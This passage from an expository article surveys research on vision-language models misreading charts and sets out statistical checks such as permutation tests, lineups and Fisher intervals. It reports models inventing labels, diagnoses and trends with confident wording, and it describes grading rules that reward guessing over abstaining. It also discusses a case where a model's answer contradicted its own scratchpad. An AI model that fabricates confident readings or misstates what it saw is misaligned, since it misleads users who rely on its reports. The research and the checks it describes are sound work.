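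Yue and colleagues had already discarded many questions that didn't require the image. They gave the original questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped any question that at least three of the models usually got right. One of them, Llama-3-70B, wrote "I do not see the image" and then correctly ordered the stages of a viral infection from general knowledge. A chart question about whether taller people weigh more would also be answerable without the chart.

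### Answers that match no option

When a prompt lists the permitted answers, some replies will match none of them, and the researcher has to decide how to score those replies. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, scored their results two ways. CHART-6, their suite of six chart-reading tests, has 851 questions, and they asked eight models each question ten times. The models are now old, and the best was GPT-4V.

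No model answered in the required format every time. LLaVA1.6-Yi-34B used it in 32 percent of its replies, and the far smaller MatCha-0.3B in 83 percent. According to the paper, excluding invalid replies raised accuracy by about 0.12 on the multiple-choice tests and 0.04 on the numerical ones. The paper also describes the 0.12 increase as the more modest one, so the two figures may be swapped.

Some of the conclusions depended on whether invalid replies were left out or counted as wrong. On questions from ChartQA, a widely used chart benchmark, GPT-4V trailed people by 6 points when invalid replies were left out and by 26 points when they counted as wrong. On CALVI, a test built around misleading charts, the best model was the tiny Pix2Struct-0.3B under the first scoring method and GPT-4V under the second.

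Strict scoring can also put a model that guesses below chance. Suppose a model guesses among four answers on every question, but only a third of its replies are valid. It scores 25 percent if only valid replies are counted and about 8 percent if invalid replies are marked wrong. A clearer instruction that made every reply valid would raise the strict score from about 8 to 25 percent, again without any improvement in how the model reads the plots.

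The mix of questions matters as well. VLAT, one of the tests in CHART-6, has 34 questions with four answers, 3 with three answers and 16 true-or-false questions. Random guessing would therefore score

$$\frac{34 \times \frac14 + 3 \times \frac13 + 16 \times \frac12}{53} \approx 0.33$$

A score of 40 percent on this test sounds poor but not hopeless. Corrected for guessing, it is only about 0.10.

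Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, tested three prompts on 107 of the hardest CHART-6 questions, all of which GPT-4V had consistently failed. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each answered every question five times per prompt. The first prompt began with the general CHART-6 instructions, which include the sentence "Your answer must be one of the choices provided." The second had the question alone. The third replaced the instructions with GPT-5's description of the chart's appearance, which left out all data values.

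GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by roughly 20 to 40 points. On the multiple-choice tests, its odds of a correct answer were about 4.3 times as high, which would raise a model's accuracy from 40 to 74 percent. The prompts didn't reliably change accuracy on those tests, and on numerical questions the added description increased GPT-5's errors. The comparison with GPT-4V is biased because the questions were chosen for GPT-4V's failures, and almost any other model would do better on them. This bias doesn't apply to the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

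This is good evidence that a better model can matter more than better wording. It is weaker evidence about listing the permitted answers, because Yang and Chen removed the general instructions rather than the list of answers. They could also have missed a moderate effect. The coefficient for removing the instructions was 0.02 with a p-value of 0.93. For a model with 40 percent accuracy, the implied 95 percent interval runs from about 30 to 52 percent.

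Wording can have a much larger effect on simple visual tasks. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Claude's accuracy through the API was 98.6 percent with the full prompt and 50.1 percent with a reduced one. Claude could evidently read nearly all of these symbols, so testing it with only the reduced prompt would have badly underestimated its ability to read them.

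### Definitions, hints and smaller images

Some prompts also explain what the question means, which can make a model actually better at telling cases apart. In *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?*, Alexander, Nanda and colleagues (2024) gave three OpenAI models charts from Twitter and asked how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that each chart used a particular trick, such as a truncated axis or cherry-picked data. The test had 1,618 cases of a trick and an equal number of charts without one.

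The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen misleading chart gets a higher certainty score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Like the d′ measure from signal detection theory, AUC doesn't rise just because a model gives every chart a higher score.

When the prompt gave only the name of the trick, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.724. Adding a definition raised it to 0.821, and the other two models improved by even more. For "setting an arbitrary threshold", which means choosing a convenient cut-off to support a claim, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.351 with the name alone. It tended to give clean charts higher scores, probably because it misinterpreted the phrase. The definition raised its AUC to 0.614. For "truncated axis", whose name almost explains itself, the definition raised GPT-4o's AUC only from 0.623 to 0.645. Its errors there apparently didn't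 come from misinterpreting the term, and may have come from misreading the axis.

The definitions came from the same earlier study as the chart labels, so they also gave the models the labellers' criteria. That help is legitimate, but it clarifies the question without improving how well the models see the charts. More text didn't always improve results. When Alexander and colleagues added three examples to the definitions, GPT-4o's AUC on tricks of chart design fell from 0.875 to 0.702.

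*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) reports the opposite case, in which naming the right answer barely helped. Its test, HC-Bench, has 112 generated scenes, each with a word or an object hidden in its large-scale light and dark areas. A person can usually find it by squinting or stepping back. When 11 models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were asked whether anything was hidden in the image, most scored zero. The researchers then named the hidden content, for example by asking whether the word "POLO" was in the image. Most scores stayed at zero, and the best was 10.7 percent, for one model on hidden objects.

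Random guessing would have been right half the time on that yes-or-no question, but these models scored far below that because they nearly always answered that the hidden content wasn't there. The hint alone is a poor test of whether a model can see the hidden content, because every image contained what the question named, and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. But the result does show that a model can score far below chance even when the prompt contains the exact word it needs.

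Asking the models to zoom or adjust the contrast didn't help either. When the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels and asked the original question again, all 11 models found at least 91 percent of both the words and the objects. For the words, only an exact match counted and there was no list to choose from, so the models had almost no chance of guessing correctly. Li, Cai and Wang suggest that fine texture hides the shape in the full-size images, and that shrinking them removes this texture.

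The gorilla in the step-count plot is also a large shape made of small details. Shrinking that plot and asking an open question about it would be an easy way to test whether the same remedy works on data plots.

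## Why do models answer confidently instead of saying they cannot tell?

In most of the experiments described so far, models that couldn't make out a plot gave a definite answer instead of saying so. The best-known explanation is the way tests are scored. Other explanations are that models can describe an image without using it, and that some questions assume there is something to find.

### Grading that rewards guesses

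On most tests of language models, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions, which over time favours models that guess.

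The remedy is to take points away for errors. If an error costs L points, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set the right-hand side equal to t and solve for L:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) At 80 percent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 percent confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

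Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk. They want these stated penalties in the popular tests rather than in separate tests for hallucination. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

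### Does grading explain the habit?

The journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment with four models from 2025. The researchers asked each model the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, first without mentioning a scoring rule and then with the rule in the prompt. The prompts described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from the published scores and could be off by about a percentage point.

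| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1, rule not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule raised every score, so the models did adjust to the penalties, but not by enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when the prompt stated the rule, which is worse than they would have done by abstaining on every question.

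The researchers also tried a safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47 to 15 percent, but also cut its right answers from 49 to 36 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Part of that improvement came from a change in method, because when guessing carried no penalty, the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

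The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, but not that these scores caused models to guess in the first place. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The table also gives a reason to doubt it, because Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1 percent, although their developers compete on much the same public tests. Developers' own training choices must also matter a great deal.

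Training a model to follow a stated confidence threshold has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method that put confidence targets in the prompt failed to make models behave differently for different targets. The paper proposes another method, RLEC, to teach models to adjust their behaviour to the target.

The grading account has further gaps when applied to plots. "There is no relationship" is a full answer to a question about a null plot, so ordinary grading rewards it. Grading would encourage models to invent trends only if the tests contained so few null plots that models usually scored better by claiming a trend.

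The other gap is that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Suppose a model assigns a 95 percent probability to the familiar downward slope in the reversed horsepower plot. It should answer even when an error loses 9 points, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.9. A penalty only discourages answers the model is unsure of, so it can't correct a strong prior expectation.

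Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at that stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Reading a trend from a plot differs from recalling a birthday because the evidence is in the model's input. It is closer to their example of letter counting. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though they had told it to give a number only if it knew. The prompt contained the word, but the model received it as tokens rather than letters.

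Even so, confident errors are not inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, notes that a model can always abstain when it is uncertain.

### How often do models abstain on charts?

VLAT, the chart-reading test with 53 questions, lets people skip a question by choosing "Omit". In *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, Pandey and Ottley (2025) gave it to four models from 2024. In pilot runs, the models never chose "Omit" unless the prompt explicitly told them to consider it. The final prompt included this instruction and discouraged guessing. The table shows averages over ten runs. Its last column applies Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3, which the original study did not use.

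| Model | Right | Omitted | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0 | 4.3 | 12.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 3.8 | 22.8 | −42.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.5 | 11.9 | 18.6 | −33.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.2 | 4.3 | 25.5 | −53.3 |

Gemini skipped 22.5 percent of the questions, and the other models skipped 7 to 8 percent. Pandey and Ottley take this as a sign that Gemini was more aware of its uncertainty. It may also have followed the instruction more readily. Gemini was still right on only 55 percent of the questions it answered, about the same as GPT-4o.

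The comparison with a penalty of 3 is harsh, since nobody told the models about it. VLAT's own scoring is much milder, subtracting 1/(k − 1) points for an error on a question with k answer choices, or a third of a point when there are four. Putting L = 1/3 into the formula gives a threshold of 0.25, which is the chance level. Under that rule a blind guess scores zero on average, so a model with any useful information should answer.

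VLAT's questions all have answers in the chart. Removing the answer is a better test of abstention, and Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* Their benchmark, SciFigBench, has 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. In 228 of them, the researchers blurred one piece of text, such as a category name, that nobody could work out from the rest of the figure. They then asked eight models what the text was, without mentioning the blur.

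Gemini 3.1 Pro said that something was unreadable in 71 percent of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19 percent. GPT-5.2 did so in 8 percent and gave a specific answer in 96 percent, so at least 4 percent of its replies did both, for example by saying that a label is obscured but seems to be a certain word. That is more honest than inventing an answer without a caveat. In one chart, the blurred label read "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure.

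GPT-5.2 and Gemini described the original figures about equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 on a 100-point scale, so poor chart reading doesn't explain the gap between them. When the blurred text could be inferred from the rest of the figure, such as a missing number in a regular axis, 59 percent of GPT-5.2's answers and 66 percent of Gemini's were correct. When it could not be inferred, only 5 to 14 percent of the eight models' answers were correct. GPT-5.2 was therefore much better at filling gaps when the figure contained clues, but it rarely told the user when there were none.

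The form of the request also mattered. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable text in 23 percent of cases when asked only to describe the figure, but in 8 percent when asked about the text directly. Oamen and colleagues call this a "must answer" bias and suspect that training for helpfulness causes it, though they did not test that. Gemini's rate rose instead, from 59 percent in descriptions to 71 percent under direct questions. So a direct question doesn't force a model to invent an answer, and developers have some control over whether it does.

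The benchmark has no scatter plots, and a missing label is easier to define than a missing trend. A model that reports a blurred word as unreadable might still describe an upward trend in randomly scattered points.

### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

Couch and Altman suspected early on that their model had never received the horsepower plot. They were wrong, but the suspicion was reasonable. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that didn't exist, and the models usually described them confidently.

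Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as text, with no image and no hint that one was missing. They tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among others. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data," most models did this 90 to 100 percent of the time.

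The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted "ninety-eight people" in a crowd and read out a Texas licence plate. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each described the textbook features of its answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image. Diseases outnumbered normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore still receive an alarming diagnosis.

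The exact rates depend on the method. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted a reply as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so an evasive reply could count. The medical prompts also falsely stated that one image was attached. The researchers included this line to imitate the information that software sends with real images, but it gave the model evidence that an image was there. In the companies' own chat apps, models mentioned the missing image more often, until the researchers added a similar line.

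Phantom-0 gave the models no data at all, unlike the blank-image trials. The experiment shows that a fluent, detailed description of an image is not evidence that a model used the image, or even had one.

### High scores with the images removed

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established tests, three of them medical. Four models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers call this ratio the mirage score:

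$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

The mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, does not correct for lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five answer choices per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9 percent without images and 65.5 percent with them, for a mirage score of 67 percent. Correcting both accuracies for guessing lowers them to 30 and 57 percent and the mirage score to 52 percent, which is still high for a test of medical images.

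The paper also states that the models' accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. Its counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two tests. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, the model answered 32 percent of questions correctly without images and gained another 37 percentage points with them.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled real readings of an X-ray.

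The model couldn't process images, so it had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, not how to read X-rays. Training on 100,000 examples gave it this advantage over the radiologists. The result shows that the test is badly flawed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the multimodal models can see. The equivalent on a chart test would be a model that learned that the answer to questions about advertising and sales is usually "positive correlation".

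Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to compare models more fairly. Every model first takes the test without images. The researchers then delete each question that any model got right and run the models on the remaining questions with images. With three models, the filter removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in each of three tests.

Much of that loss could be luck. Suppose three models guess independently among five answers and the text gives nothing away. The chance that at least one of them gets a question right is

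$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

The filter would then delete about half of a sound test. The remaining questions may also be unusually hard, because they include those whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

| Test | GPT-5.1, full test | GPT-5.1, filtered | Gemini 3 Pro, full test | Gemini 3 Pro, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 67.1% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 41.1% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
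| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 15.4% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

On MicroVQA, both models fell to about 20 percent, the score expected from guessing. On MMMU-Pro, the college-level test that includes charts, they still answered about 70 percent of the filtered questions correctly, so they clearly used the images. Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that went through the filter together.

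Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5. The researchers suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists, using clues in the question that it otherwise neglects. They acknowledge that this is an inference. The new prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, which alone may have changed the answers.

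### Questions that take a pattern for granted

A question about the type of fracture in an X-ray assumes that there is an X-ray and that a bone is broken. A model may answer partly because it accepts those assumptions. "How strong is the correlation in this plot?" similarly assumes that there is a correlation, just as the request for "the regularity" in random numbers assumed that there was one.

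A picture can also prompt a false assumption. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed models pictures that resembled famous optical illusions but contained no trick, such as two circles that really were different sizes. Many models treated them as illusions anyway. They seem to have responded to the familiar illusion rather than the picture they were given, much as models did with the altered flags and animals.

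SciFigBench tests models with three kinds of question based on false assumptions about real charts. Some mention an element that isn't in the chart, for example by asking how a result compares with a nonexistent benchmark line. Others include a wrong value, such as 20 for a bar that shows 14. The rest ask for something the chart can't provide, such as the statistical significance of a difference when the chart shows only the values. A reply scores 1 if it rejects the assumption or says the information is missing, 0.5 if it hedges, and 0 if it accepts the assumption.

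| Model | Element that isn't there | Wrong value | Information not in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

Models sometimes do say they cannot tell. Gemma 3 scored 0.93 when the chart lacked the requested information, but it usually accepted a mention of an element that didn't exist. When a question asks for a p-value, the model can check whether the chart has one, whereas a question that mentions "the benchmark line" in passing assumes the line exists and asks about something else. Oamen and colleagues call mentioning a nonexistent element the most effective kind of deception for all eight models. Their scores support that for five of them, but GPT-5.2 and one other model did slightly worse with wrong values,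 and Phi-4 did equally badly with both.

The questions in SciFigBench contained definite false statements. None asked about the strength of a correlation in a null plot, so it is still unknown how much that wording raises the rate of invented trends. A simple test would be to show models the same null plots with "How strong is the correlation?" and "Is there a correlation?"

### Confident wording, confidence and lying

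Assured wording is a poor guide to accuracy, as the descriptions of the Douglas fir plot showed. Researchers can measure confidence separately, for instance from the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this kind of measure predicted the errors of Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and error rate across 14 levels of confidence. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39 percent. By the formula for penalties, that threshold is right for a test where the penalty for an error is 0.386/0.614, or about 0.63 points. Gemma accepted far more risk than most people would want from someone reading their data, although it guessed less often than would be optimal on a test with no penalty.

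Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use entropy, a standard measure of spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of answers with a given meaning. Suppose a model describes the same plot ten times, and four answers are "rising", three are "falling" and three are "no trend". H is then about 1.57, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three meanings, even if every answer sounded certain. If all ten answers are "falling", H is 0.

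Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. The invented tissue slides seem to fit this definition, since two models gave unrelated answers to the same question. But a model can also be wrong when it is consistent and highly confident by any measure. The 2025 horsepower answers do not seem arbitrary, because three models agreed on the same wrong slope.

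A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Inventing a label for a blurred region is a lie only if the model has registered that it can't read the label and answers anyway to create a false belief. The experiments on charts and missing images record what models wrote, which is not enough to establish either condition.

The bluffbench run in which the model's final answer contradicted the correct reading in its own scratchpad comes closest to evidence of a lie. Ignorance is a poor explanation for that contradiction, but the familiar slope may have overridden the correct reading when the model wrote its answer, without any aim to deceive. To show such an aim, a test would have to include a goal that misleading the user served, and the false report would have to disappear when that goal was removed.

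## How can a false claim about a plot be caught?

A wrong description of a plot can sound just like a right one, so readers have to check it against the data. Asking the model to look again is a weak substitute. Instructions to set aside prior knowledge barely helped the models Altman and Couch tested with famous datasets. Anyone with the data file can check a claim more reliably with a calculation that takes a few seconds.

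### Compute the claimed statistic

If a model reports a correlation, an analyst can compute r from the same rows and columns that the plot shows, then put an interval around it. A common method, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts r to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The 95 percent interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. Converting both ends back gives an interval for r.

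The reversed horsepower plot has 32 cars and an r of about 0.78, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.89. That rules out the "strong" negative relationship that Claude Sonnet 4.5 described. In the study-hours data, an r of 0.16 with 75 students gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.37, which includes zero.

The calculation can mislead if it uses the wrong data. In the gorilla conversation, the code had swapped the men's and women's files, so computing r again from the same variables would have repeated the mistake. The interval also assumes that the rows are independent and roughly normal.

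Claims about a distribution need a different statistic. If a model calls a histogram "roughly normal", an analyst might check the claim with a Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a low p-value when the data depart from a normal curve. *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing* recommends looking at a plot as well, and warns against treating a p-value of 0.049 as very different from one of 0.051. With thousands of rows, the test can flag departures too small to matter.

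### Shuffle one variable

A permutation test asks how often chance alone would produce a correlation as large as the real one. The steps are:

1. Compute r for the real data.
2. Leave one variable as it is and put the values of the other in random order.
3. Compute r for the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles in which r is at least as far from zero as the real r.

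If B is the number of shuffles and c is the count from step 5, then the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

The 1 counts the real data's order, which is one of the possible orders. It also keeps p from being zero, since no finite number of shuffles could justify that.

With very few points, one can check a claimed correlation against every possible order of the y values. Suppose five points have x values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and y values of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Their correlation is 0.8, which a model might well call strong. The y values have 120 possible orders, and r is 0.8 or more in eight of them and −0.8 or less in another eight. The p-value is therefore 16/120, or about 0.13, so a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of a relationship with only five points.

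The study-hours data have an r of 0.16. About 1,700 of 9,999 shuffles would give a correlation at least that far from zero, so the p-value is about 0.17. This does not test the jump in scores between 20 and 25 hours.

A different statistic would find the jump, such as the largest gap between the average score in any five-hour band and the average outside it. The analyst would have to search for the largest gap again in every shuffle. Otherwise they would be comparing a band chosen because it stood out with bands that weren't chosen that way, and even random data would look remarkable. The jump would easily pass this test, because shuffling would almost never gather all the high scorers into one band.

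Shuffling also assumes that every order of the values would be equally likely if the variables were unrelated. Data collected over time often break this assumption. For example, a company's sales and its number of employees may both drift upward for separate reasons. Shuffling the months removes the drift, so the correlations in the shuffled data are small and the real one looks strong by comparison.

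Nor does a low p-value show that the data are sound, since the correlations in the gorilla data would pass easily.

### Hide the real plot among null plots

A lineup, which uses an observer instead of a statistic, would expose the gorilla. The analyst makes 19 null plots, for instance by shuffling one variable 19 times, and puts the real plot at a random position among them. Someone who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, which matches the usual 5 percent threshold.

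Lineups also work for histograms. To check a claim that some values are roughly normal, the null plots can show random samples from a normal distribution with the same average and spread.

More observers give a more precise result. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability that at least as many observers would pick the real plot if it were no different from the rest. If ten people look and four pick it, that probability is about 0.001, assuming independent guesses. But all ten see the same 19 null plots, and one of those may be eye-catching by chance. A simulation that allows for this gives about 0.003.

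*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) used lineups to study how people judge regression residuals. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the value a fitted line or other statistical model predicts. If the model suits the data, a plot of residuals against predictions should show no pattern. A curve means the model has missed a bend in the relationship, and a fan or butterfly shape means its errors are larger for some predictions than for others.

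The researchers recruited 443 people online and collected 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups. Participants could choose more than one plot, or none if they saw no difference. For the main comparison, 11 people judged each lineup, and the researchers ran a standard statistical test for the same fault.

| Fault in the real plot | Lineups in which people detected it | Lineups in which the standard test detected it |
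|---|---|---|
| Curve | 32% | 69% |
| Uneven spread | 56% | 76% |

The people detected a fault that the test had missed in only one lineup. That plot had a butterfly shape and just 50 points.

Every real plot in this comparison contained a fault by design, so the extra faults the tests detected were real and the people had missed them. Li, Cook and colleagues still prefer the people's judgements, because many of the missed faults were too slight to affect later analysis. That preference is reasonable when deciding whether a model is good enough to use, but the test is better for checking whether a faint pattern exists. Unlike the test, the lineup doesn't require anyone to specify the pattern in advance.

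The researchers also recommend removing axis labels or making them generic, which matters even more for a language model.

### Train a computer to judge the plots

Recruiting observers takes time, so the same group trained an image-recognition network to replace them. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes training the network on 80,000 simulated residual plots to estimate how far each one departs from a plot with no fault. A pilot version that processed a whole lineup at once performed poorly, so the final network scores one plot at a time. The test rejects the statistical model if the real plot scores higher than all 19 null plots.

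The network's decisions matched people's for about two-thirds of the lineups from the earlier experiment. They matched the standard tests more often, for 86 percent of plots with uneven spread and 80 percent of those with curves. Its scores were least accurate for plots with no fault, because it tended to detect some pattern in noise. The comparison with null plots compensates for this, since their scores are inflated too.

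The network also flagged the residuals of the dinosaur dataset, though two of three standard tests did not. The best version used images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

The researchers have since released the network as software, described in *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (2026). By default, it compares the real plot with 100 null plots. In an example that predicts cars' stopping distances from their speeds, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04, because three null plots scored at least as high as the real one. The software also detects a significant fault when a straight line is used to predict fuel efficiency from horsepower in the unaltered mtcars data. A language model that describes this relationship as strongly negative has the direction right but may be missing a curve.

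The network was trained for one kind of statistical model and one style of plot. It also can't explain its results, so an analyst still has to look at the plot.

No published study seems to have tested language models on lineups. A model might have trouble reading 20 small plots in one image, or tend to pick the same position when it can't tell the plots apart. Placing the real plot at random keeps that tendency from biasing the result. But repeated runs of one model are not independent observers, so ten matching answers are much weaker evidence than the same choice made by ten people.

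The scoring approach would avoid the crowded image. An analyst could show a model the real plot and 99 shuffled versions, each in a new conversation, and ask it to rate the strength of any relationship from 0 to 10. If the model gave "study hours" and "exam score" a 6 regardless of the points, the real plot would score no higher than the shuffled ones, and the p-value would be close to 1. This exposes an unsupported claim even when the labels stay on the plot, but checking a single claim takes 100 requests.

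### Check the wording against the plot

A sentence about a correct number can still be misleading. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EDAgent, a system that writes reports about data files. EDAgent uses a plot to test each finding rather than to illustrate it.

EDAgent has a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, write code to calculate the statistics, then runs it. GPT-5.1 summarises the results and names something that could make each finding misleading, such as an outlier or a very small group. The system then draws a plot that should reveal the problem. GPT-5.1 compares the plot with the finding and decides whether to retain, qualify or reconsider the original interpretation. It has to name the feature of the plot it based its decision on.

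In one example, the correlation between horsepower and sales for a set of passenger cars was about −0.34. In the plot, the Dodge Viper was far from the other cars, with about 450 horsepower and low sales. The rest formed a loose cloud with no clear line. EDAgent kept the correlation but added that the Viper might strongly influence it.

The next step is to recompute r without the Viper. EDAgent could only recommend this, because its reading of a plot can't trigger a new calculation. The reader therefore learns that the correlation may be fragile, but doesn't get the recomputed value needed to check.

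Fu and colleagues ran the system on 87 public datasets. GPT-5.1 graded each report once, from 1 to 5, on six criteria.

| Criterion | Reports with the top grade |
|---|---|
| Clear line of analysis | 96.6% |
| Use of plots to check statistics | 93.1% |
| Accurate numbers that agree with the plots | 87.4% |
| Specific next steps | 75.9% |
| Value added by the plots | 70.1% |
| Warnings about problems in the data | 52.9% |

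These grades are weak evidence of how many false claims the system catches. GPT-5.1 graded reports that it had helped to write, so it could repeat its own misreadings, as the paper acknowledges. It also saw only a sample of information about the data. The researchers did not compare EDAgent with a version that lacked the checking step, and they did not plant errors for it to find. Running the system with and without the check on altered data, such as the reversed horsepower table, would give a much better measure of how many false claims it catches.

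The lowest grade, for warning about problems in the data, is still informative because EDAgent can check only the problems it asks about. Nearly half of the reports got less than full marks on this measure.

The procedure is still worth following by hand. An analyst can write down the computed value, what might make it misleading, what the plot shows, and the revised sentence. The plot should show only the points at first, because Posit found that models were less likely to notice a fault after adding a fitted line.

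### Measure the model's false-positive rate

To learn how far to trust a model in general, an analyst needs to test it on a set of plots with known answers, because checking claims one at a time doesn't show this.

The set should mix plots that contain a relationship, null plots, and blank plots that have axes but no points. The relationships should vary in strength and direction. The null plots can conveniently be made by shuffling one variable in each plot that contains a relationship. The original and shuffled plots then have the same values along both axes and differ only in how those values are paired.

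Blank plots show what the model writes when there is nothing to read. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (Hong, Seto and colleagues, 2025) used a similar control, comparing the answers of older GPT and Gemini models with and without the chart.

The axis labels should be neutral, such as x and y, and so should the prompt. Tartaglini and colleagues used these labels in their tests of small models, but their prompt described each plot as "displaying the relationship between two quantitative variables". That wording was harmless when the task was to count or locate points, but in a test with null plots it would suggest that there is a relationship to find, so "Describe what this plot shows" is safer.

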